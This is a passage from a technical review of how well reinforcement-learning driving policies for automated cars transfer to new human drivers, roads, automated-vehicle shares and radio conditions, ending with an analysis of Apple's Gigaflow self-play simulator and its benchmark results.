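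Policies trained among moderate drivers or in mixed traffic transferred best. Valiente and colleagues suggest that this is because the automated cars encountered both situations in which the human drivers yielded and situations in which the cars had to guide the traffic themselves. The result for moderate drivers is the stronger evidence of robustness, because those policies were trained without any drivers who kept a time gap below one second. Mixed traffic already includes aggressive drivers, so testing among them presents nothing new to a policy trained in it.

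### A score that trades crashes for distance

The comparisons rest mainly on the adaptation error, the weighted sum of crashes and lost distance. A policy that crashes in 3 percent of episodes and covers 90 percent of the maximum distance scores

⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10 = 5.33

and a policy that crashes in 8 percent of episodes but covers the full distance scores

⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 0 = 5.33

The second policy crashes almost three times as often, yet both get the same robustness score because one percentage point of crashes always counts the same as two percentage points of distance. The longest average distance that Valiente and colleagues report is 397 metres, so one more crash in every 100 episodes counts the same as an average run that is eight metres shorter. Few people would accept this trade on a real road. Valiente and colleagues also plot crashes and distance separately for all 64 combinations,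 and the crash rates are the better guide to safety.

### How often the cars crashed

Valiente and colleagues also compared their full method with four alternatives in traffic with each type of driver. The figures are the percentage of episodes with a crash and the average distance travelled.

| Design | Crashes, aggressive | Crashes, moderate | Crashes, conservative | Distance, aggressive | Distance, moderate | Distance, conservative |
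|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, two-dimensional image network | 31.2% | 25.4% | 14.0% | 316 m | 302 m | 274 m |
| Earlier altruistic design | 21.3% | 12.7% | 1.6% | 339 m | 333 m | 269 m |
| Actor-critic learning, image history | 14.8% | 9.4% | 1.1% | 341 m | 328 m | 267 m |
| Q-learning, image history | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 359 m | 341 m | 284 m |
| Full method with safety filter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 397 m | 354 m | 281 m |

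Every design crashed most often among aggressive drivers. The earlier altruistic design had 1.6 crashes per 100 episodes among conservative drivers but crashed 13 times as often among aggressive ones, so testing it only among conservative drivers would make it look fairly safe. In aggressive traffic, the human driver failed to merge or exit in 28.9 percent of episodes with the weakest design and 0.1 percent with the full method.

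These figures measure transfer less directly than the 64 combinations do. Valiente and colleagues write only that they trained the designs "in the same situations", so the rise in crashes could reflect unfamiliar drivers, harder traffic or both. Distances also can't be compared between driver types, because all five designs travelled farther among aggressive drivers than among conservative ones.

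Adding the filter seems to have greatly reduced crashes. Among aggressive drivers, the full method crashed in 0.2 percent of episodes, compared with 3.1 percent for the closest alternative, which also uses Q-learning and a history of images. Valiente and colleagues credit the filter, although the full method also introduced a more general reward. The 0.2 percent rate is uncertain. If it came from 1,000 episodes, it would represent two crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent.

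However, the filter cannot replace cooperation. It can stop a car from moving into an occupied space, but it does not make the car slow down early to open a gap for someone else. The cars in the transfer tests apparently had the filter too, and those trained among conservative drivers still did poorly among aggressive ones.

Cooperation also brought larger benefits as human drivers became more aggressive. Valiente and colleagues compared altruistic with egoistic cars, using two and four automated vehicles, and the altruistic cars' advantage grew in both cases. Changing how closely the human drivers followed increased the advantage more than changing how they switched lanes, probably because the scenes involve more following than lane-changing. Some of the growth is expected, since cooperation can prevent more crashes where egoistic cars crash more often. Still, if a policy has not learned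 to cooperate because the drivers in training were patient, it lacks that skill in aggressive traffic, where it would help most.

### A shift of 5 or 10 percent

A more recent study found that a change in human drivers had almost no effect. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) trained automated cars to change lanes to form platoons, driving one behind another. A car in a platoon receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio and can follow it with a time gap of one second, instead of the 1.5 seconds it keeps behind a human driver, so more cars fit on the road.

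The simulator places 24 vehicles on a three-lane road for 80 seconds. Once a second, each automated car moves left, moves right or stays in its lane. The cars share one reward, which rises with speed and time spent in platoons and falls with collisions, short times to collision and lane changes. The learning method, QMIX, estimates the value of each car's actions and combines these estimates into a team value. The team value never falls when one car's estimate rises, so each car can choose its own best action independently.

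During training, each simulated human driver was conservative, normal or aggressive, with a time gap of 2.0, 1.5 or 1.0 seconds respectively. All had a reaction delay of 0.8 seconds. After training, Mu and colleagues shifted the car-following and lane-changing parameters of all human drivers by 5 and 10 percent, first towards aggressive driving and then towards calmer driving. They ran 100 episodes for each shift, with half of the vehicles automated.

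Without a shift, an average of 89 percent of the automated cars were in a platoon. With the shifts, the platoon rate, average speed and road capacity changed by well under 5 percent, and the number of lane changes by at most about 4 percent. None of these measures rose or fell steadily as the shift grew. The standard error of the platoon rate was about 0.7 percent, so the test would usually have detected a change of 3 percent.

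The policy therefore handled these shifts, but they were small compared with those in the earlier study. The desired gaps are for a car following another at a steady 20 m/s.

| | Time gaps in training | Time gaps in the test | Desired gaps in training | Desired gaps in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiente and colleagues, conservative to aggressive | 3 s | 0.5 s | 66 m | 11 m |
| Mu and colleagues, 10 percent more aggressive | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s | 0.9, 1.35 and 1.8 s | 22, 32 and 43 m | 19, 29 and 38 m |

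Even after the largest aggressive shift, the normal and conservative drivers keep time gaps within the range used in training. Only the aggressive drivers fall outside that range, by 0.1 seconds, which is two metres at 20 m/s. The test therefore checks robustness to small calibration errors more than robustness to unfamiliar drivers.

Mu and colleagues attribute the result to their network's inputs, which give the positions and speeds of other vehicles relative to the car. They argue that a uniform change in driving style leaves the important features largely unchanged. This explanation cannot be enough on its own, because the network that Valiente and colleagues used also received relative speeds and still transferred badly from conservative to aggressive traffic.

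The task may explain more, because an automated car forming a platoon mainly needs other automated cars and a gap to move into. It does not need human drivers to yield to a third vehicle, so it depends less on their courtesy. The policy also operates within safeguards. One rule blocks lane changes that would leave less than 2.5 seconds to a collision with a vehicle in the target lane, another stops two automated cars from taking the same gap, and a separate controller keeps the distance to the car ahead. With these safeguards in place, the learned policies had no collisions in 100 unshifted episodes at each of three penetration rates, so a low crash rate reflects the safeguards as much as the policy.

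The shift test also covered only the learned policy. In unshifted traffic with half of the vehicles automated, a hand-written rule that seeks out platoons reached a platoon rate of 79 percent, and MOBIL alone reached 70 percent. The results don't show whether these simpler rules would have performed equally well under the shifts.

From this result, an engineer can conclude that a policy trained among varied drivers will probably still form platoons in this kind of traffic if the estimate of drivers' time gaps is off by 10 percent. Mu and colleagues expect the benefit to persist under "realistic variation in human driving styles", but their test was too narrow to show this. Valiente and colleagues show that a policy can fail when every driver switches from very patient to very aggressive, but few roads would see such a complete change.

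How well a policy transfers also depends on more than the size of the change. Policies trained among moderate drivers generally transferred well, even though moving to aggressive traffic halves everyone's time gap from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds, a shift five times the largest that Mu and colleagues tested. Moderate traffic had apparently already forced the automated cars to make room some of the time. When judging whether a policy will cope with new drivers, it therefore helps to check whether the drivers in training ever gave it a reason to learn the behaviour it will need.

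### Disturbances from real driving

*CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), a different work from *CaRL*, compared IDM drivers with recordings from a 6.75-kilometre stretch of the I-24 motorway. The recordings provided 172,000 acceleration measurements from cars that had followed another car in the same lane for at least five seconds. These accelerations ranged from about −3 to 3 m/s², while those of IDM drivers with added random noise stayed mostly between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². The share of accelerations within that smaller range differed by 24 percent between the recordings and the simulation.

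Some of this timidity comes from the settings. Poudel and colleagues used a standard maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², so without the noise their IDM drivers could not have reproduced the strongest recorded accelerations. The aggressive drivers of Valiente and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they can accelerate at 7 m/s². Neither group of simulated drivers matches the recordings, where most accelerations are gentle and a few are strong.

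Poudel and colleagues therefore built a driver model in two parts. When a simulated driver is close to the car ahead, a network trained to imitate the recorded drivers sets the acceleration. At longer distances, the simulator draws the acceleration from a probability distribution. This adds disturbances of a realistic size, which matter for a policy meant to calm stop-and-go waves.

They then trained two kinds of policy to control a car's acceleration. The "efficiency" policy's reward is 0.75 times its own speed minus twice the size of its acceleration. The "safety" policy's reward is 0.15 times the average speed of all vehicles minus four times the size of its acceleration. An acceleration of 1 m/s² therefore reduces the efficiency policy's reward as much as driving 2.7 m/s slower, but reduces the safety policy's reward as much as a 27 m/s drop in everyone's average speed, so training strongly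 favours smooth driving in the safety policy. Both policies also receive a forecast from a separate network, which uses data on the vehicles up to 55 metres ahead to predict whether a jam will be forming or dissolving one second later. Further reward terms depend on this forecast, for example a penalty for the efficiency policy if it speeds up into congestion.

Among the more realistic drivers, the safety policy kept the time to collision above four seconds, which Poudel and colleagues treat as the critical threshold. It also reduced the braking needed to avoid a crash by up to 80 percent. The efficiency policy improved throughput by up to 49 percent. The comparison included hand-written controllers and an earlier learned policy, reproduced with its original settings. The earlier policy had presumably trained among ordinary IDM drivers, so some of the new policies' advantage may come from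 being better prepared for strong accelerations.

These results are encouraging because the disturbances come from outside the simulator. However, the figures are the best improvements, not averages. They also compare controllers in the same disturbed traffic, so they don't measure how much one policy's performance drops when the human drivers around it change.

Drawing accelerations at random doesn't reproduce people's tendency to keep accelerating or braking for several seconds. If the simulator drew a new, independent value every 0.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the changes would largely cancel out. After five seconds, the driver's speed would typically have changed by only about 0.7 m/s, compared with 5 m/s for a person who accelerates steadily at 1 m/s². A simulation can therefore match the recorded spread of accelerations and still contain weaker disturbances than real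 traffic.

### Drivers who respond to the automated cars

People also adjust to the vehicles around them. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that driver models learned from traffic without automated vehicles may be inaccurate once people encounter them. They also note that very cautious automated cars can confuse human drivers and cause unexpected reactions. An automated car often cannot tell what kind of driver it is dealing with, because many encounters last only a few seconds.

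Their simulated drivers react to the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but the drivers' settings stay the same however the automated cars treat them. In the shift test by Mu and colleagues, each driver also keeps the same altered settings for the whole episode. A policy can therefore pass both kinds of test without encountering a driver who loses patience.

This matters especially for the merging strategy, where one automated car deliberately slows down to hold back the aggressive drivers behind it. An IDM driver will follow the slow car indefinitely, or change lanes if doing so is advantageous under MOBIL. A person might start to tailgate, or overtake and move into the gap meant for the merging car. A simulator could represent this by shortening a driver's time gap and lowering their lane-change threshold with every second they spend below their desired speed. The policy could then fail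 even if the drivers started the episode with the same settings as in training, because its own behaviour would change those settings.

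## What happens when the road, the traffic or the share of automated vehicles changes?

Even if human drivers behave as they did in training, a policy may fail on a road with an extra lane, in heavier traffic or with fewer automated vehicles around it. Early studies found that policies could cope with some of these changes, but policies did much worse in later tests on hundreds of different intersections.

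### From two intersections to nine

In 2021, Yan and Wu trained policies on two neighbouring intersections and ran them unchanged on a three-by-three grid. The intersections had no traffic lights, traffic arrived from two directions, and no vehicles turned. Before scaling, the reward was one point for each vehicle that left the network, minus five points for each collision. The policies learned to act like a traffic signal, letting a group of vehicles through from one road and then a group from the other. An automated car can do this because the vehicles behind it on a single-lane road have to stop when it stops.

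Yan and Wu compared throughput with that of traffic signals using the best timing found by a search at each traffic level. On the larger grid, both the learned policies and the simpler baselines fell further below this benchmark, especially in heavy traffic. The transferred policies still let more vehicles through than the baselines, which included signals with equal green times, adaptive signals and a rule giving one road priority.

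On the two-intersection road, results were best when 33 percent of vehicles were automated. Yan and Wu believe that lower shares gave the policy too little control and that higher shares made coordination harder to learn. At a single intersection with traffic from four directions, results were clearly better at 50 percent than at 33 percent, perhaps because there were more lanes to coordinate. But Yan and Wu tested each policy at the share it was trained with, so these results don't show how well a policy works at a different share.

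The larger grid was also a fairly easy test because it was nine copies of a familiar intersection. The simulated human drivers simply waited, but Yan and Wu warn that real people would probably drive differently if automated cars began directing them through intersections without signals.

### From one lane to several

Researchers often use a single-lane ring to train policies that damp stop-and-go waves, because it is quick to simulate. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, identified two problems with training on a ring. On a small ring, the effect of a car's braking travels backwards around the circle until it reaches the cars in front, whereas on a motorway it only affects the traffic behind. A single-lane ring also has no drivers cutting in from the next lane.

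To weaken the first effect, Kreidieh and colleagues first trained with one automated car on a ring of 250 to 360 metres, then continued training on longer rings with two, three and four. They inserted and removed cars at random to imitate lane changes. They then ran the policies, without further training, on a simulated mile of the multi-lane I-210 motorway in Los Angeles, with 5 percent of vehicles automated. They had matched the ring's simulated human drivers to an existing model of that motorway, so the main change was the road.

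Policies trained without lane changes followed the car ahead too closely and helped to pass waves on. Policies trained with about as many lane changes as occur on the motorway removed most of the waves. When training included four times as many, the automated cars left needlessly large gaps. Drivers spent less time stopped, but average speed and throughput fell. The main comparison measured only the time spent stopped, so it would not have shown these drops.

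*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) reports that a congestion measure from earlier research can be manipulated on open roads, where vehicles join and leave. A policy could, for example, raise the average speed on a stretch of road by holding cars back at the entrance.

### Choosing the training traffic

A policy for real roads also has to work as traffic varies through the day. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) trained 30 policies at a single-lane merge, one for each combination of three levels of traffic on the main road, five shares of automated vehicles from 10 to 100 percent, and even or random spacing of the automated vehicles. They then tested the policies with 1,600 to 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and up to 40 percent of vehicles automated.

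The most robust policy was trained in the heaviest traffic, with 30 percent automated vehicles at random positions. It improved on all-human traffic even when only 1 percent of vehicles were automated. By contrast, a policy trained with 1,650 vehicles an hour did worse as traffic increased. Random spacing in training gave better results, including in tests with even spacing, probably because the training included both clusters of automated vehicles and long stretches without any.

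Zhang and colleagues then tested the best policy on two new roads. When they added a second ramp, the policy still helped, but its advantage shrank as they reduced the distance between the ramps from 800 to 200 metres. The policy receives information only about the next merge, so a car approaching the first ramp cannot respond to a jam at the second. On a two-lane main road with automated cars only in the right lane, outflow rose by about 4 percent and average speed roughly doubled compared with all-human traffic.

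The results on the new roads are more convincing than those at the single-lane merge. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for each combination and chose the best one by its scores at that merge, so luck in training may have inflated those scores. Their two measures, outflow and speed, also provide little evidence about crashes.

### Hundreds of real intersections

Testing on one or two chosen roads can also give the wrong impression of which training method is best. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) showed this for traffic-light control by comparing four learning methods with two conventional ones on 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City. Each method's score was its average delay relative to that of a signal with fixed, untuned timing, so lower is better. One learning method, IPPO, had scored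 0.84 on the single intersection used in earlier work. Across all 164 it scored 1.7, the worst of the six and worse than the untuned signal. Both conventional methods, a tuned fixed-time signal and a simple adaptive rule, beat all four learning methods.

Jayawardana and colleagues trained a separate model for each intersection, but the learning methods still did badly. No policy had to cope with an unfamiliar road, so the failure was in the training methods. A method that works at one merge may still fail at another, even with retraining.

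A single policy has a harder task when it must work at many different intersections. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 16,334 intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities. The intersections differ in lane length, slope, speed limit and signal timing, whereas the nine in Yan and Wu's grid were alike. Variations in traffic, weather and other conditions bring the total to about a million scenarios. The automated cars have to reduce emissions from all vehicles, for example by slowing early for a red light, without reducing the number of vehicles that get through.

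With a third of vehicles automated, Jayawardana and colleagues trained four common learning methods on 282 intersections in Salt Lake City and, separately, on 621 in Atlanta. All four failed at many intersections in the city they had trained for, either raising emissions or reducing throughput compared with simulated human driving. They then tested the two better methods in harder conditions:

- **New combinations of familiar features.** Each feature value had appeared in training, but never in these combinations. Human-like driving did better in almost every case.
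- **A new city.** Policies trained in Salt Lake City performed poorly in Atlanta.

The scoring is strict, because any loss of throughput sets an intersection's emission benefit to zero. Even so, the failures within one city show that unfamiliar roads are only part of the difficulty, since these methods had not learned a policy that worked across the intersections they were trained for.

### Unfamiliar shares of automated vehicles

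More recent policies have done better, though mostly on a narrower range of roads. In *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a road with bottlenecks and 25 vehicles, 40 percent of them automated. They then moved the bottlenecks and changed the traffic. A safety-critical event in the table is a collision, an emergency stop, or a gap or time to collision below a set limit.

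| Lanes lost | Vehicles | Automated | Speed, all human | Speed, learned policy | Safety-critical events, all human | Safety-critical events, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 (as in training) | 40% | 16.1 m/s | 19.0 m/s | 7.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 30 | 30% | 15.2 m/s | 18.5 m/s | 8.0% | 0% |
| 25% | 40 | 20% | 15.0 m/s | 17.2 m/s | 8.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 30 | 30% | 9.3 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 20.0% | 20.0% |
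| 50% | 40 | 20% | 8.4 m/s | 12.7 m/s | 19.0% | 8.8% |

In the mild bottleneck, the policy kept its safety record and most of its gain in speed. In the severe bottleneck, it made traffic much faster, but with 30 vehicles the traffic was no safer than when all the drivers were human. Liu and colleagues changed the share of automated vehicles and the total number of vehicles together, so the policy always controlled between eight and ten cars. The test therefore shows what happens when more human drivers surround about the same number of automated cars, but it can't separate the effect of a lower automated share from the effect of more crowding.

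Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, changed one condition at a time. Their policy controls whether the first automated car in each lane stops or enters an intersection without signals. Automated vehicles made up 50 percent of traffic in the main setting, and the same policy was also run at 25 and 75 percent. All vehicles got through at both of these shares. The average crossing took 23.7 seconds at 25 percent, 21.9 at 50 percent and 18.2 at 75 percent. Traffic volume had a larger effect, and crossing times ranged from 15 seconds in light traffic to 45 in heavy traffic.

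The share of vehicles in a collision stayed below 0.4 percent through all of these changes and when Fan and colleagues altered the number of lanes. In heavy traffic it was 0.1 percent, but it rose to 8.4 percent when they also made most of the human drivers aggressive and added abrupt manoeuvres such as emergency braking and forced lane changes. In this study, aggressive drivers and abrupt manoeuvres had a far larger effect on collisions than a new road layout or a different share of automated vehicles.

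### A learned policy with a planner behind it

A policy that transfers badly can do less damage if it only adjusts the decisions of a conventional planner. *CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that chooses accelerations along fixed paths. The learned policy proposes changes to a car's speed, its arrival time at a conflict point and its position in the road. A selector then simulates the next few seconds with and without the proposal. It accepts the proposal only if the simulation shows no collision involving an automated car and at least as much progress as the planner would make alone.

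Fang and colleagues tested driving policies at a merge, a roundabout and an intersection, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of vehicles automated, and did not retrain between shares. They counted an episode as a success if every vehicle got through in time without a collision or other violation.

| | Success, planner alone | Success, with learned policy | Delay, planner alone | Delay, with learned policy |
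|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9% | 100% | 13.7 s | 10.3 s |
| Roundabout | 71.7% | 98.8% | 30.0 s | 21.8 s |
| Intersection | 86.9% | 89.0% | 11.5 s | 10.6 s |

The improvement over the planner is clear at the merge and the roundabout, but the planner was not always the strongest baseline. A different conventional controller succeeded in 98.3 percent of roundabout episodes with almost the same delay, 22.0 seconds. At the intersection, Fang and colleagues deliberately chose many scenes that the planner handled badly, so the gain in ordinary traffic may be smaller.

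No automated car collided in 480 episodes on each type of road. If the episodes were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent per road type, but they may not be, because many reuse the same layout with a different share of automated cars. The planner alone and three other conventional methods also had no such collisions, while a learned policy without the selector crashed in 0.8 percent of intersection episodes. The planner and the selector therefore probably account for much of the safety record. In a related set of training runs, the selector rejected the learned proposal in 31 percent of decisions.

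Each episode had six to twelve vehicles, all present from the start, so no queue could build up from new arrivals. Fang and colleagues leave continuous traffic, uncertain driver responses and communication delays to future work. Uncertain responses could matter most, because the selector, like the safety filter that Valiente and colleagues used, depends on accurately forecasting what human drivers will do.

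### Late and lost messages

Many cooperative policies depend on radio messages between vehicles. Smith and Ahmad (2025) point out in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* that most earlier work assumed these messages arrive instantly and synchronously.

Fan and colleagues tested their intersection policy with messages about vehicles' positions and speeds delayed by up to 180 milliseconds, and separately with up to half of the messages lost. When a message is missing, a car uses the last one it received. Completion and collision rates hardly changed, but crossings took longer, by one to two times the normal variation between episodes. The extra time seems to come mainly from cars waiting when their information was late or missing.

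These disturbances are physically modest. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds. If the cars send ten messages a second and half are lost at random, the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 32, and the car moves about seven metres in that time. A lorry blocking the signal could cause a much longer gap.

The cars also signal to each other whether they intend to go. Delaying or dropping some of these messages had little effect, but removing them altogether cut the share of vehicles that got through from 97.5 to 90.8 percent and raised the share in collisions from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Tests with partial message loss are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a complete radio failure.

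Training can also include the delays. Smith and Ahmad measured them on their own hardware and used the measurements in simulation. For platoons, *DCT-MARL* (2025) adds the delay and the car's own past actions to the observation, so the policy can account for what has happened since the message was sent. It also changes which vehicles communicate as connections get worse.

### What ties a policy to one layout

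A policy transfers more easily if its inputs mean the same thing on every road. Yan and Wu's policy receives each observed vehicle's speed and distance to the intersection, so a car 30 metres away travelling at 10 m/s produces the same numbers at any of the nine intersections. The intersection policy in *CoopDistill* also receives each car's position in the scene and the coordinates of its exit. At an intersection with exits in different places, the policy would receive coordinates that never occurred in training.

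The input also has to accommodate different numbers of vehicles. Yan and Wu observe a fixed number per lane and fill empty places with default values. Fan and colleagues represent traffic as a graph, with a node for each vehicle and links between them, so the same network can process a two-lane or a six-lane road. Valiente and colleagues use an image centred on the car for a similar purpose, which lets one network design handle both merging and exiting.

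Relative inputs alone are not enough for a policy to transfer. Kreidieh and colleagues trained policies on a ring road using only the car's own speed, the gap ahead and the leader's speed. These inputs mean the same on a motorway, but the policies transferred badly until training included cars cutting in. The policy that Zhang and colleagues tested at closely spaced ramps, by contrast, lacked an input for the second jam. Adding that input would probably not help without further training on roads with two ramps, because a policy trained at a single merge could not have learned how a jam beyond the merge should affect its driving.

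## Can a policy trained only against copies of itself drive among humans?

Self-play replaces the scripted drivers with copies of the policy being trained, so nobody has to write a driver model, and the traffic improves along with the policy. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy does at least as well against an unfamiliar opponent as against a perfect one. Driving has no such guarantee because it depends largely on coordination. When two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, they pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Copies of one policy can learn either habit, but a copy that has learned to swerve left will hit a person who swerves right.

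### One network drives everyone

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested self-play on a very large scale with Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a synthetic town map. There are eight maps with 136 km of lanes in total, and random stretching, shearing and mirroring turn them into 128. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, with up to three waypoints on the way. One network makes all the decisions:

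1. For each road user, the network receives that user's own speed, size and handling, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the distance to the next waypoint. It also receives the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 others within 200 metres.
2. It picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.
3. The simulator moves everyone forward by 0.3 seconds and adds random disturbances.
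4. Each road user collects its own reward. The training program updates the network after every 128 such steps.

The policy is small, with 3 million parameters. A second network of the same size estimates future rewards during training, which brings the total to 6 million.

In Gigaflow, cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians differ mainly in size. A pedestrian is a very small vehicle that steers like a car and cannot step sideways. *SHRED* (2026), a more recent self-play system, gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

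### Drivers with different rewards

At the start of each episode, every road user draws its own reward weights at random. The table lists the most important terms.

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × own speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
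| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −weight for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Driving against the lane direction | A small loss per second | 0.00025 to 0.025 |

These ranges produce very different drivers. Suppose a light will stay red for another ten seconds. Waiting delays every later reward by 33 decisions, which, at a discount factor of 0.999 per decision, lowers the present value of a 1-point waypoint by about 0.03 points. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.5 does better to wait, while one with a weight of 0.01 does better to go if the junction is clear. The penalty for driving against traffic at 10 m/s is less than 0.003 points a second at the bottom of the lane-direction range, so a few drivers will do it to avoid a detour.

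In reward conditioning, the network receives the reward weights of the road user it is controlling. A single network can therefore drive cautiously or recklessly, and an engineer can choose the style after training by setting these inputs. If the weights varied but the network did not receive them, it could learn only one compromise style for all road users.

Gigaflow also varies how strongly cars respond to the throttle and steering, from 20 percent below normal to 25 percent above, and gives them top speeds from 13 to 30 m/s. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes they are all off. Up to 5 percent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake hard for no reason. The training program discards the data from these drivers, so the policy learns to cope with their behaviour without learning to imitate it.

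### Why hidden differences should help

The network does not receive the goals or reward weights of other road users, and it has no memory. It therefore treats two approaching drivers with the same position, speed and size identically, even if only one is about to yield. Its best action is the one that works best on average across all the drivers who could look like that.

Gigaflow's own numbers show how strongly this favours caution. Suppose a car can cross a junction now, in front of an approaching driver, or wait three seconds. Waiting costs about 0.01 points for a waypoint worth 1. If the car has a collision weight of 3 and is moving at 10 m/s, a crash costs 4 points. Crossing now pays only if

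p × 4 < 0.01

where p is the probability that the other driver will not yield and the cars collide. The car should wait if p is more than 0.25 percent, or one in 400. (The calculation leaves out rewards the car would miss after a crash, which would make waiting even more attractive.) If all the drivers were identical and always yielded here, p would be zero, and the policy would learn to cross every time. A few drivers with low collision weights are enough to change that.

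Valiente and colleagues got a similar benefit by mixing three types of driver. Gigaflow's drivers instead vary along a continuous range, and they become more skilled during training.

But the variety covers only what the designers chose to randomize. Apart from the faulty moments, all the drivers use the same network and competently pursue high rewards. None of them waves another car through, hesitates out of confusion or becomes angrier after a long wait. Training with hidden differences should therefore make a policy robust to drivers with other priorities, but there is less reason to expect it to cope with drivers who think differently.

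### A trillion decisions

Most driving is uneventful, and a network learns little from it. After each batch of driving, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore compared the estimated result of each decision with the second network's prediction. They discarded decisions for which the difference was less than 1 percent of the largest recent differences. This removed about 80 percent of the data and more than doubled the speed of training. In shorter runs without this filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes and failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time.

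The full run covered a trillion decisions and 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km. By comparison, the 20,000 episodes that Chen and colleagues used for their merging policies add up to at most 111 hours of traffic.

The scale mattered for the harder manoeuvres. In one test, an obstruction closed all lanes of a highway but one, and copies of the policy had to merge:

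- After 100 million decisions, the cars left their lanes and crashed.
- After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past.
- After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes merged.
- After 100 billion, or 90 million km, all of them got through reliably.

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, took the full trillion.

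### Cooperation without a reward for it

No driver in Gigaflow is rewarded for helping another, even though these merges look cooperative. Every Gigaflow driver is at 0 degrees on the angle φ that Valiente and colleagues used to balance a car's own interests against those of others. This holds even though the drivers share a network, because the training program updates the network with data from all the drivers but evaluates each action only by the reward of the driver who took it.

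Cooperation can still emerge where it serves the driver who cooperates. If a merging car is likely to push in anyway, the car behind does better to slow down than to crash, and both drivers lose time in a gridlock. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that a small reward for moving forward made policies better at avoiding gridlock. During training, the researchers observed zipper merges, where cars from two lanes take turns.

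This kind of cooperation has clear limits. A driver on a highway gains nothing by braking for a car that will otherwise stop at the end of the ramp. The waiting driver can't return the favour either, because the network has no memory of who helped whom. The strategy of holding back the traffic behind so that a stranger can merge would be a pure loss for the car doing it. Gigaflow's tests measure whether the tested car arrives safely and efficiently, not whether it improves traffic for everyone else, so they provide little evidence on whether self-play could replace training on a shared reward.

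### Results on three test beds

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training on any of them. The table compares it with the strongest competing method in each test. The CARLA scores are averages of three runs.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best rival | Type of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, basic test routes | 93 | 90 | Hand-written |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | Hand-written |
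| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Hand-written |
| nuPlan, val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 | Search over paths from a learned model |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | Imitation of recorded drivers |

Beating specialists on all three benchmarks is unusual for a single policy, especially because the benchmarks reward different things. The nuPlan and Waymax results are also evidence that the policy can handle new roads, because it trained only on altered CARLA maps and these scenes come from real cities. Its inputs in those scenes contained real errors, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment.

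The CARLA results provide weaker evidence about roads. The traffic and staged emergencies were new to the policy, but the street layouts probably were not, because it had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's towns. On the LAV routes, the rival's score had a standard deviation of 9 points, so a 7-point lead could be due to chance. On the other two sets of routes, the Gigaflow policy sometimes left the road, but the hand-written driver did not.

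Among the other val14 results that Wu and colleagues list, the best policy trained purely by imitating human drivers scores 85.4. Imitation teaches a policy what people did in the situations they encountered, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning makes those mistakes in simulation and learns from them. Self-play may not explain the whole advantage over imitation, however, since *CaRL*, another policy trained by reinforcement learning, scores 90.6.

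### Who caused the collisions?

The policy collided in 15 of the 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision, and by their classification none was the policy's fault. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or swerving to avoid them. In the other two, another vehicle had disobeyed a traffic light.

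nuPlan's automatic rule is less forgiving. The policy scored 98.4 percent on the term for at-fault collisions, which corresponds to about 18 scenes with a full penalty. The rule therefore blamed the policy for roughly as many collisions as the audit excused. The audit is probably closer to the truth for cars that start out overlapping. Whether a more cautious driver could have avoided a swerving pedestrian is a matter of judgement. Even a count of zero avoidable collisions in 1,118 scenes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27 percent.

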